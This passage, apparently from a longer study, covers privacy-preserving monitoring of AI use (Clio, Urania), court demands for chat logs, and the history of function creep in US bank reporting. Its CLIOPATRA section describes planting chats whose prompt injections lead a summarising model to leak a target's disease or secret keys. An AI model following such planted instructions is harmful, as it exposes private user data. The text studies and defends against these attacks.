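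Dividing trust protects better against thieves than against governments. A thief has to break into each organisation separately, but one law could compel every keyholder in a country. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest running Prio's servers in different countries, so that police who seize the servers in one country can't identify users. Foreign keyholders could protect an escrow in the same way, but they could also delay or block a justified request during an attack.

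## Private monitoring systems in use and the attacks on them

AI companies already use software to summarise what millions of people ask their models to do. The best-documented system is Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). It doesn't need a list of categories in advance, so it can find uses of AI that nobody thought to look for.

### From conversations to clusters

Clio processes a sample of conversations in five steps:

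1. A language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details. If Clara had asked Claude for help with leaving Peter, the answer might be "The user asked how to find a divorce lawyer."
2. Software turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters.
3. Clio drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.
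4. A larger model reads some of the answers in each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model rates each summary for privacy on a scale from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those with low ratings.

Staff can then browse the clusters on a map or in a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set, about harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Human reviewers compared 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors were in long conversations, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

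The privacy test used 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of which contained information that could identify a person, a small group or a particular organisation. After the first step the figure was about 1.5%, and none of the final cluster summaries contained such information. However, these ratings came from a language model, which had scored 98% on a test of 1,237 examples. The unsafe examples in that test were harmless summaries with invented private details added, so the score is good evidence that the model can spot a name or an address, but weaker evidence that it can spot a combination of ordinary facts that fits only one person.

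Clio has no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues explain that differential privacy is difficult to apply to a system that writes detailed descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect protections applied one after another.

### Safety searches that lead back to accounts

Clio has helped Anthropic find abuse that wasn't visible in single conversations. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of an automated spam network, and Anthropic banned them. Anthropic also used clusters to find accounts that were producing sexually explicit role-play from an identical complex prompt, and people who were reselling access to Claude. It ran Clio before the 2024 US elections and after releasing a model that could operate a computer, because it couldn't predict how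 people would misuse its models in either case.

Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers. They had flagged people who wanted help with their résumés and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how hard a monster could hit. They had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

Anthropic turns off some of Clio's privacy protections for safety work. It keeps the small clusters, skips the privacy rating, and can trace the results to individual accounts. A few authorised employees can then read conversations that the system has flagged. The spam cluster was large and spread over many accounts, so it would probably have met the usual minimum size. The resale of access involved only "several accounts", so that cluster might have been too small. Anthropic couldn't have banned anyone without knowing which accounts were in the cluster.

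Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio can't find an isolated case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations. They also say it can't prove a harmful pattern is absent, and that Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster of conversations.

### Outside researchers and coding agents

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR each studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's conversations came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the method now covers agents as well as chats. However, METR was estimating how much time the agent saved programmers, not looking for dangerous goals.

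The researchers received only cluster descriptions and totals. Anthropic's staff read every description first and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters in each study, mostly to avoid publicising ways around Claude's safeguards. When a study reveals violations of Anthropic's rules, the company passes the aggregated results to its enforcement team, so a study of ordinary use can also start an investigation.

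The pilot exposed an accuracy problem that matters for any private monitor. The categories depend on how a researcher words a question, and errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, the public collection of chats, but some that worked there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however trivial. The cluster descriptions also sometimes overstate safety issues, partly because the prompt that generates them encourages the model to describe harm clearly. A safety monitor's questions would mostly be about harm, so they would need to let the model answer that nothing was wrong.

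Anthropic also hired privacy specialists at Imperial College London to attack the published results. They had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credit, and they failed to identify any user. They did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description repeated distinctive wording from the software. In response, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster size substantially.

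The appendix also gives an example of how to recover a missing number. If a cluster of 100 conversations is 70% "low" frustration and 29% "medium", the remaining one must be "high", even if the table omits that row. Anthropic counts this as a privacy harm only if it reveals something about an identifiable person. In a registry of goals, the omitted row might describe the only person in a town looking for a fertility clinic.

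### Planting chats to expose someone else's

Clio's minimum cluster size is meant to hide each person among others, but an attacker can supply the other members of the cluster. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests this attack on a local copy of Clio. The hypothetical attacker already knows a person's age, sex and at least one symptom, and wants to learn the person's disease.

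Suppose Clio only publishes summaries of clusters with at least 50 chats. The attacker submits 49 that resemble what the target probably wrote. If the target's chat joins them, Clio publishes a summary; otherwise, it drops the cluster. The planted chats also contain prompt injections that tell Clio's own models to keep medical details in the summary. The attacker then only has to read the published results.

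Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on 100 artificial medical chats, each mixed with 1,000 real conversations from WildChat. A language model that saw only the target's age, sex and one symptom guessed the disease correctly in 22% of cases. The table shows how much better the attacker did after reading Clio's summaries. In the last two columns, the attacker answers only when a summary appears to contain the target's disease.

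| Models used in the copy of Clio | Diseases correctly named | Chats for which a cautious attacker gave an answer | Cautious answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

Clio protected the most people when it ran on Claude, the model Anthropic wrote its prompts for, but the attacker could still be confident about one in six. Larger samples protected more people. With Claude, a cautious attacker who knew five of a target's symptoms answered for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, though the answers at the largest size were still all correct.

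Annamalai and colleagues separately ran the privacy rating on 163 summaries from which the attack had extracted a disease, and it flagged none of them. More than half received the top score of 5. The model's stated reasons were that the summaries contained no names or places and that age and sex were common demographic information.

The attack also works outside medicine. In another test, users told the AI to include a secret access key for a web service exactly as written, and the attacker recovered 56 of 100 keys. Agents often handle such keys, but the chats in this test used a template that made the keys unusually likely to remain in the summaries.

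When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In an appendix of August 2026, Anthropic says planting conversations is possible but far too difficult for the reward. It argues that attackers wouldn't know when researchers were sampling conversations or what they were studying. The attackers' chats would also have to be randomly sampled from a very large volume of traffic, and the resulting summary would have to pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or an acquaintance of one, might know a study's design, and that malicious users already send Claude conversations in bulk. They also show that the hidden instructions can make the summary look like a harmless request for a paper about Covid and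 a disease, so a human reviewer might approve it.

Random sampling is probably the strongest part of Anthropic's answer. If a study drew a hypothetical one in 1,000 conversations, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 chats for 49 to be drawn. The target's chat would still have a 99.9% chance of being left out, so an attempt to expose one particular person would nearly always fail.

A goal registry would lose this protection if its monitor had to check every agent, because the target's entry would always be in the data. An attacker might then need only 49 false entries. Estonia's limit of one agent per person would make the attack harder, because the attacker would need 49 accomplices or stolen identities.

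Annamalai and colleagues think similar systems at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are also vulnerable, but haven't tested them. OpenAI's system sorts chats into fixed labels and publishes only results that cover at least 100 users, so an attacker has much less text to steal.

### A formal guarantee and its cost

Researchers at Google designed *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) to produce summaries like Clio's with differential privacy. The software groups conversations into clusters using a differentially private method and adds noise to the cluster sizes. It then takes a sample of conversations from each cluster, and a model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list. The software adds noise to the keyword counts, and a second model writes a summary using only the most common keywords. Because the second model does not receive the conversations, an attacker's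 planted instructions cannot make it copy from them.

Liu and colleagues tried this on a public collection of chats and measured how many topics in the ordinary summaries also appeared in the private ones. Each total for ε below is the sum of the amounts they used at each stage.

| Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|
| No limit | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even ε = 5 is weak protection by the standards of the earlier calculations. Urania therefore lost nearly all the topics before its guarantee became strong, as the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Liu and colleagues couldn't determine which topics disappeared, but they suspect the method systematically excludes certain types of conversation. If those are the rare ones, the private summaries would omit the conversations that matter most for safety monitoring.

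The remaining summaries were no worse than the ordinary ones. Language models used as judges picked the private version in 62 to 70% of comparisons, but rated both below 1.4 out of 5 on average.

The guarantee covers only single conversations, and Liu and colleagues leave the protection of whole users for later work.

Annamalai and colleagues ran their attack against a version of Urania whose keywords were the possible diseases, which is the worst case for privacy. At ε = 50, between 58% and 100% of the cautious attacker's answers were right, depending on the model. At ε = 25, this fell to between 15% and 51%, because the noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary and the attacker couldn't tell it from a real one. Both settings give weaker privacy than anyone would normally choose for real use.

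Google has since used Urania with a far stricter limit. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, analysed 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to make or edit images. The total ε was at most 0.04 per conversation, so including a conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely. The researchers sorted the conversations into roughly 800 clusters without looking at any images or prompts. They found, for instance, that users asked for people in the picture in nearly 80% of the conversations about social and viral images. The noise prevented precise comparisons of some finer details, such as prompt length.

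Such a low ε is possible partly because the questions were broad and the conversations were a random sample. Sampling strengthens the guarantee because any one conversation probably isn't in the data. If each has a chance q of being included, an analysis with a limit of ε on the sample has a limit of only

ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1))

for the whole population. With q = 1% and ε = 1, this is about 0.017.

But sampling is a poor way to find a few dangerous agents. If ten agents shared a harmful goal, a 1% sample would miss all of them about 90% of the time. Sampling works for Google's purpose because Google can tell that football shirts are popular without seeing every picture of one.

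### Phones and browsers

Private counting has also worked outside AI. During the Covid pandemic, Apple and Google's exposure notification system warned people whose phones had been near an infected person's. In parts of the United States, phones whose owners agreed also sent statistics about these warnings to health authorities through Prio, the system that splits each entry between servers. A non-profit organisation and the US National Cancer Institute each ran one of the two servers. The authorities could count warnings without learning who had received one, but the totals left out everyone who hadn't turned the system on or hadn't agreed to share statistics.

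In 2024, Mozilla tested a similar method in its Firefox browser to measure whether advertisements led to purchases. The feature was on by default, and the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint objecting that Mozilla hadn't asked users first. The cryptography limited what advertisers could learn, but whether Firefox should have been collecting the data for them was still in dispute.

Apple faced a much larger dispute over a system designed to detect crimes. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would compare photographs with a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. Cryptography would prevent Apple from reading the matches until an account had about 30 of them, and Apple's staff would then review them. Security researchers and civil liberties groups feared that a government could order Apple to add other images to the list, such as political posters. Apple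 promised to refuse any such order. It postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022.

The earlier design that opens a user's record after several matches with a list of suspicious goals has the same weakness.

### Twenty million chats in a copyright case

Private summaries don't protect the raw conversations a company keeps. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they wanted its chat logs to find out how often ChatGPT had reproduced their articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended that September.

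On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations. They were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business, education and API customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). OpenAI objected that 99.99% of the conversations had nothing to do with the case. Wang considered the sample small compared with the "tens of billions" of logs OpenAI held, according to Analytics Insight's *Judge Orders OpenAI to Hand Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*. OpenAI had to remove identifying details first, and much of the data was restricted to the lawyers.

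OpenAI had offered to search the logs itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers' work. That would have exposed far fewer users, but the newspapers would have had to rely on their opponent's search. Wang rejected the offer, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. In March, Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs of ChatGPT output from before it had a filter for copyrighted text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

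Removing identifying details led to another dispute. The newspapers say OpenAI deleted so much from the 20 million conversations that the court called them unusable, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*. They also allege that OpenAI already had about 78 million de-identified conversations, collected before the lawsuit and used for its own research on copyright. In July they asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and hiding its search tools, as Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports. In early November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the case without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

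Nobody had accused the users of anything, but their conversations became evidence because OpenAI had them on record when it was sued. A goal registry would face similar requests from divorcing spouses, business rivals and anyone suing an AI company, and de-identification would protect people only as well as the earlier experiments suggest. An agency that held only noisy totals would have no individual entries to hand over.

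### Which tasks still require individual records

The systems in use divide the work of a monitor roughly as follows.

| Task | Can a monitor do it from private results? |
|---|---|
| Describing common uses | Yes. Clio does it without a formal guarantee and Urania with one |
| Counting a known event across many devices | Yes, if enough people take part |
| Noticing a large coordinated campaign | Probably, though Clio's known successes came from runs with fewer protections |
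| Stopping the accounts behind a campaign | No. Anthropic had to identify and investigate them |
| Finding a small group or one dangerous user | No system here has done it |
| Checking that a summary is accurate | Only partly, by testing the method on public or artificial chats |

Clio and Urania protect privacy only in the results they produce. The provider still holds the conversations and uses its models to read them. Only the system for Covid statistics kept individual entries from every organisation that handled the totals, and it counted simple events that a phone could report without interpreting text.

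A safety agency could avoid holding its own registry by writing the questions, having each provider run them, and receiving only the clusters, as METR did with Claude Code. If a cluster looked dangerous, the agency could ask a court for the accounts behind it. This would be slower than searching a registry, and the agency would have to trust the provider's answers or send auditors to check them.

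## How bank reporting in the United States outgrew its first purpose

A law requiring AI providers to report their users' goals would resemble one that American banks have followed for more than 50 years. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, banks report certain transactions to the US Treasury, which keeps the reports in a database for investigators to search. Since then, the government has found new purposes for the reports, collected many more of them and let more agencies read them. Congress voted for some of these changes, but others came through inflation, agreements between agencies or official guidance, with much less debate.

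### The $10,000 cash report

Congress wanted the Bank Secrecy Act to produce records highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, and it was particularly worried about Americans hiding money in secret foreign accounts. The act let the Treasury decide which cash transactions banks had to report, and in 1972 the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000. When a customer deposits or withdraws more than that in cash in a day, the bank must file a currency transaction report, even if nothing looks suspicious. The report includes the person's name, address and taxpayer number.

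The threshold is still $10,000. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, calculates in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that it would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation since 1972. In real terms, the threshold had fallen by 86%.

If the reporting threshold had risen with inflation since 1972, banks would have filed at least 90% fewer cash reports in every year from 2014 to 2023. Reporting expanded because the threshold stayed fixed while prices rose, so nobody had to propose or defend the change. A goal registry that covered only agents able to spend more than a fixed sum would expand in the same way.

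### Two Supreme Court rulings on bank records

Banks and customers challenged the act under the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld its recordkeeping and reporting rules 6–3. The Court reasoned that a bank takes part in its customers' transactions and already has most of the information, so the government could reasonably require it to report "abnormally large" transactions. It didn't decide whether cash reports violated the customers' own rights, because the customers who sued hadn't claimed to make transactions above $10,000.

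The Court approved the threshold partly because $10,000 was abnormally large at the time, though Anthony argues that this was the only reason. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting rules would raise difficult constitutional questions, because financial transactions can reveal a person's activities, associations and beliefs. Justice Douglas, who dissented, thought the transactions already being reported revealed these things. He wrote that a person's cheques identify their doctors, lawyers, creditors, political allies and religion, which is much the same list that Clara's agents would produce.

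The second case, *United States v. Miller* (1976), began with an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia. Federal agents sent subpoenas to a suspect's two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court held by seven votes to two that he had no Fourth Amendment right to object, because the papers were the banks' business records and a customer who reveals his affairs to a bank takes the risk that it will pass them to the government. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

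The banks had copies to hand over because the Bank Secrecy Act required them to keep records. Under the two rulings together, the government could require banks to record their customers' transactions and could then collect those records without a warrant.

Congress restored some protection in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants someone's bank records must generally notify that person, who can challenge the request in court. But the act exempts the reports that banks have to file, and it doesn't apply to state governments.

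### New duties and purposes from Congress

In 1986 Congress made it a crime to structure transactions, which means splitting them into smaller ones to avoid a cash report, even if the money is lawful. A goal registry would need a similar offence to stop people from dividing one revealing task into several unremarkable ones.

In 1992 Congress authorised the Treasury to require suspicious activity reports, and banks began using a standard form for them in 1996. The bank decides that something looks wrong, such as a run of deposits of $9,500, and explains why in writing, but it must not tell the customer. Because each report starts from a suspicion, these reports could have replaced many of the cash reports, but GAO found that the Treasury made only minimal changes to the older system. A 1994 law required the Treasury to exempt more transactions, and new exemptions followed in 1997 and 1998.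 Large banks told GAO that they rarely use the exemptions because filing the cash reports is quicker, cheaper and less risky.

The USA PATRIOT Act, which became law on 26 October 2001 after the attacks of 11 September, added intelligence work against international terrorism to the purposes of the reports. Section 314(b) of the act lets banks exchange information about customers they suspect. Section 314(a) lets investigators ask banks whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect. These requests go through the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that runs the database.

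FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 1,065 of these requests in the year to September 2025, 58 about terrorism and 1,007 about money laundering. The figures show how an emergency law can end up serving mostly everyday police work, though they don't show a change of purpose, since Section 314(a) covered both crimes from the start.

Section 314(a) may be the part of the system most worth copying for AI agents. Investigators need a reasonable suspicion about someone before they ask banks for information, and the banks search their own records and report only the matches. In one year, these requests named 6,883 subjects, while banks and other businesses filed more than 26 million cash and suspicious activity reports.

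Congress widened the act's purposes again in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which added preventing money laundering, tracing criminal money and assessing the risks that banks face. Congress also told the Treasury to review the reporting thresholds by January 2022. The Treasury still hadn't delivered that review in July 2024, according to GAO.

### What grew without a vote

About 335,000 financial institutions and other filers now send reports to FinCEN. The cash report remains by far the most common.

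| Report | What triggers it | Filed in fiscal 2022 | Filed in fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency transaction report | More than $10,000 in cash at a financial institution in a day | 20.6 million | 21.5 million |
| Suspicious activity report | The institution's own suspicion | 4.3 million | 4.8 million |
| Foreign account report | Accounts abroad worth more than $10,000 in total | 1.5 million | 1.8 million |
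| Business cash report | A shop or other business receives more than $10,000 in cash | 431,800 | 420,400 |
| Border cash report | Someone carries or sends more than $10,000 in cash across the border | 128,100 | 132,400 |

Congress allowed FinCEN to share these reports, and an agency gets access by signing an agreement with FinCEN, without a new vote in Congress. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*, 432 agencies, with more than 12,000 authorised staff, could search the database. A year later there were 464, including local police forces, regulators and national security agencies.

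In fiscal 2025, agency staff made 2.52 million searches of bank reports with FinCEN's own search tool. Certain federal agencies made another 61.38 million through their own systems, about 96% of the total. By March 2023, nine agencies had permission to download the reports and combine them with other data. GAO found that FinCEN didn't track how these agencies used the downloaded copies, although the agencies had to keep logs. If a registry of AI agents' goals allowed such downloads, its own access controls would cover only a small part of the searches.

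The form itself also grew, and it now has 57 fields. FinCEN added boxes for gender and industry code when it redesigned the cash report for electronic filing, which became compulsory in 2013, because investigators had told it the information would be useful. Banks may leave the new boxes blank but are expected to fill them in when they know the answer, and 77% of reports from 2019 to 2023 included gender. When GAO surveyed law enforcement agencies, about 60% rarely or never used the gender field and about 75% rarely or never used the industry code. FinCEN also kept cash reports available indefinitely until it changed systems in June 2024.

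In May 2026, President Trump gave bank reporting a new purpose with an executive order directing regulators to look for signs that people without legal status were opening accounts or borrowing money. *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags' tied to customers* (Hussein and Sweet, 2026) reported that the order did not make banks record their customers' citizenship, a requirement the industry had lobbied against for months. On 5 June, FinCEN followed with an advisory listing 18 warning signs of payroll fraud and other schemes involving unauthorised workers.

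The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity* encourages banks to consider whether a customer's individual taxpayer identification number, which the tax authorities issue to people who can't get a Social Security number, is a risk factor. The notice also invites banks and the public to send tips about employers to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). A week later the Treasury made it easier for banks to share customer information with each other. The acceptable reasons for sharing now include signs historically tied to immigration status, according to ABC News' *Treasury expands bank data-sharing rules tied to Trump immigration crackdown* (2026).

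Guidance can change whom bank reports describe without changing the legal duty to file them. The advisory says that it creates no new obligations, as American Banker's *Regulators issue guidance on detecting illicit payrolls* notes, and the government can fairly say that payroll fraud and identity theft are financial crimes, which the reports have long covered. A taxpayer number is lawful to hold and only a weak sign of fraud, but a cautious bank may report a customer with one because reporting is safer than explaining later why it didn't.

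### Dropped proposals and thresholds under review

The same administration has been trying to reduce routine reporting. In October 2026, FinCEN dropped a proposed rule on cryptocurrency mixers, services that pool customers' coins to hide where they came from (Pape, 2026, *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*). It also dropped a 2020 proposal on cryptocurrency wallets that people control themselves. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve abandoned a plan to lower the threshold at which institutions must keep records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*).

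Those proposals had never taken effect, so dropping them prevented new reporting but didn't remove any. Other measures reduce or postpone actual duties. FinCEN has put off until 2028 a requirement for investment advisers to file suspicious activity reports. It had also ordered currency exchanges, money transfer shops and similar businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware* describes a replacement order that starts at $1,000, still only a tenth of the national threshold. In September 2026 FinCEN was applying that order to certain businesses in Texas and New Mexico, according to Blankenship (2026), in *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions at Border Money Services*. The Treasury has also narrowed the federal register of company owners, and 21 attorneys general are contesting the change in court, according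 to Nguyen (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats*.

The $10,000 threshold may be raised next. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties pressed FinCEN's director to raise it (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

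If both trends continue, banks will file fewer reports while the government uses them for more purposes. The number of entries in a registry would therefore be a poor measure of function creep, the use of records beyond their original purpose.

### Arizona's database of money transfers

Arizona provides the clearest case of function creep in American financial records. In 2006 the state's attorney general demanded details of money transfers between Western Union customers and the Mexican state of Sonora, to investigate cross-border smuggling. Western Union fought the demand in court but settled in 2010, agreeing to supply transfer records, according to Reason. In 2014 the attorney general's office set up a nonprofit, the Transaction Record Analysis Center (TRAC), to hold them.

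TRAC covers transfers of $500 or more to or from Mexico, Arizona, California, New Mexico and Texas, even if nobody suspects the sender or recipient of wrongdoing. A father in Ohio who wired his daughter $600 for her rent in Tucson would be in the database. It held 145 million records in 2021, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group, and nearly 340 million by July 2024.

Companies other than Western Union supplied records too. Criminal Legal News reports that the attorney general's office sent them 140 subpoenas between 2014 and 2021, under a statute that a state appeals court had already said couldn't be used for indiscriminate demands. Two offices of Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE, added records of more than six million transfers through their own subpoenas. The Department of Homeland Security withdrew its subpoenas after Senator Ron Wyden questioned them in 2022.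 By then ICE and the border agency had taken over TRAC's funding because the Western Union settlement money had run out.

Wyden asked the department's inspector general to investigate, according to Common Dreams. The ACLU obtained more than 200 documents from the attorney general's office and concluded that thousands of officers from hundreds of agencies had almost unlimited access. KJZZ (2023), an Arizona radio station, reported that more than 700 law enforcement bodies were involved. When a news site later asked for more documents, the attorney general's office and TRAC each said the other had them, according to a court filing quoted by The Intercept (2025).

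In April 2025 the office of the current attorney general, Kris Mayes, said that investigators used the data only for money laundering cases. Two months later an ICE agent in Hawaii told a court that she had located a previously deported Mexican man through a money transfer company's records of 11 payments he had sent to people in Mexico. The records included his address. Prosecutors charged him only with re-entering the United States illegally. The Intercept's *ICE Hunts Down Immigrants by Spying on Their Wire Transfers* (2025) quotes a privacy lawyer who calls ICE's access to TRAC "a prime example of function creep".

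In El Paso, another agent found a woman who had overstayed her visa after she collected a transfer of less than $2,000 from her family. Neither agent named the database, so TRAC's role in the two cases is likely but unproven. When asked about the cases, Mayes's office disclosed that in late June it had cut off access for the ICE branch that carries out deportations, "for misuse of the data". The Intercept's *Many ICE Agents Lose Ability to Spy on Immigrants’ Payments to Family* (2025) reports that Homeland Security Investigations kept its access, although both agents worked there and the government had moved thousands of their colleagues to deportation work.

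TRAC had a safeguard against such searches. Under a 2023 agreement, users had to state which crime they were investigating, but the menu of crimes included "something else". TRAC has since removed that option, and users must now choose a specific racketeering offence, though they can still choose a false one. A goal registry that asked officials to give a reason for each search would have the same problem with vague and false answers as it had with its users' entries, so someone would need to check the reasons against the cases.

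### What investigators gain

Federal investigators use the bank reports heavily. Criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the tax authority, searched them in 94% of their cases in fiscal 2025. Over three years, 88.6% of the investigations they recommended for prosecution had at least one report on the main suspect, and 98% of those cases ended in conviction. The FBI arrested 5,957 people with links to the reports in fiscal 2025. About 48% of its active investigations into organised drug crime and 15% of those into international terrorism also had links to the reports.

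A link between an investigation and a bank report doesn't show that the report helped. Cash reports are so common that many shop and restaurant owners would have one whether or not they had evaded tax. Figures on how investigations began are more informative. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of new IRS criminal investigations started with a bank report. Of those, 89.3% started with a suspicious activity report, or about one in ten of all new investigations, and 9.2% with a cash report, or about one in 90 of all new investigations.

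Cash reports are more useful once an investigation is under way. Investigators look up a suspect's name and may find an account they didn't know about, or the person who carried the money for a business. In GAO's survey, 91% of law enforcement agencies called cash reports important to their work. But 90% also said they could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% thought that would have been about as efficient.

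The $10,000 threshold for cash reports may also produce evidence when criminals try to avoid it. Splitting a deposit to stay below the threshold, known as structuring, may prompt a suspicious activity report, and banks reported more than 900,000 instances of it in each year from 2019 to 2023. The IRS also objects to raising the threshold because the median cash report used in its investigations was for $12,000 to $12,543. A threshold of $20,000 would have removed at least half of those reports.

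Teams that review suspicious activity reports around the country seized assets worth $385.4 million over three years, according to the IRS. Supporters of a registry of AI agents' goals could expect some similar benefits. But most of the evidence for starting new cases comes from reports that someone filed because something looked wrong. A registry of every agent's goal would be closer to the cash report, which banks file whether or not anything looks wrong.

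### Unopened reports, costs and lost accounts

The cash report has faced doubts almost since it began. In the early 1980s GAO found that federal investigators hadn't made wide use of the act's reports and that nobody knew how useful they might be. In 1994 GAO's *Money Laundering* estimated that 30 to 40% of cash reports described routine deposits by large businesses, and that raising the threshold to $20,000 would halve the number of reports. By 2023 the same change would have removed 65% of cash reports.

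GAO's 2024 review found that banks and other institutions filed more than 167 million cash reports from 2014 to 2023, and that law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal during that time. Agencies had opened 7.6% of the oldest reports, those from 2014, through the portal by the end of 2023. GAO had comparable figures for the agencies' own systems only for 2023. In that year, agencies opened fewer than 3% of the ten years' reports through the portal and their own systems combined.

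These figures can understate or overstate how much the reports are used. An investigator can read some details in a list of search results without opening the report, and a bulk download can count as opening thousands that nobody reads. A search that finds nothing can also be useful. Still, it is hard to avoid GAO's conclusion that the Treasury could collect far fewer cash reports without losing much. The agencies disagree, and 76% of those surveyed thought a higher threshold would harm their work.

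FinCEN's cost estimate works out to about $3.40 per cash report, or $73 million for the 21.5 million filed in 2025. Some banks and credit unions told GAO that the true cost was between $10 and $81 per report. At those rates, the 2025 total would be $215 million to $1.7 billion, though the higher figure comes from very few institutions.

Customers also lose privacy. Three banks told GAO that they collect personal details for cash transactions well below $10,000, in case several in one day add up to more. Many banks said that some customers cancel or split a large transaction when asked for their details. Splitting it can be a crime, so the bank may file a suspicious activity report on a customer who wanted less attention. In a 2021 government survey, wanting more privacy was the third most common reason people gave for not having a bank account.

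A bank that has reported a customer several times may decide that the account isn't worth the legal risk and close it. The secrecy rule prevents the bank from mentioning the reports, so the customer can't correct a mistake in them. FinCEN's annual review counts reports, searches and arrests but not closed accounts, so it covers the benefits of reporting but omits this harm. If AI providers had to report suspicious goals, they would have the same reason to drop customers whose work looked risky, such as security testers and biologists.

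### Phone locations and agents' instructions

Companies now hold records that reveal much more than a bank statement did in 1976, and the Supreme Court has become less willing to apply *Miller* to them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it ruled five to four that collecting seven days of a suspect's location records from a phone company was a search, for which police generally need a warrant. The Court reasoned that phones are so much a part of daily life that people don't really choose to share these records. The decision left *Miller* in place for bank records.

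*Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, went further. In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia of $195,000, and police obtained a "geofence" warrant that made Google identify the phones near the scene. The Court ruled 6–3 that this was a search, even though it covered only a short time and the suspect had turned on Google's location history. In Justice Kagan's view, people don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Alito argued in dissent that the suspect had no expectation of privacy in the records. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026).

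*Every Phone Leaves a Trail* (2026), a law firm's analysis, interprets the decision as protecting any historical location data that phone apps generate. It doesn't cover agents' instructions, but Clara's lawyer could argue that they reveal at least as much as her location, and that giving them to a provider is becoming ordinary. Searching a goal registry would also closely resemble a geofence search, in which police start with a place and look for everyone who was there, except that police would start with a purpose.

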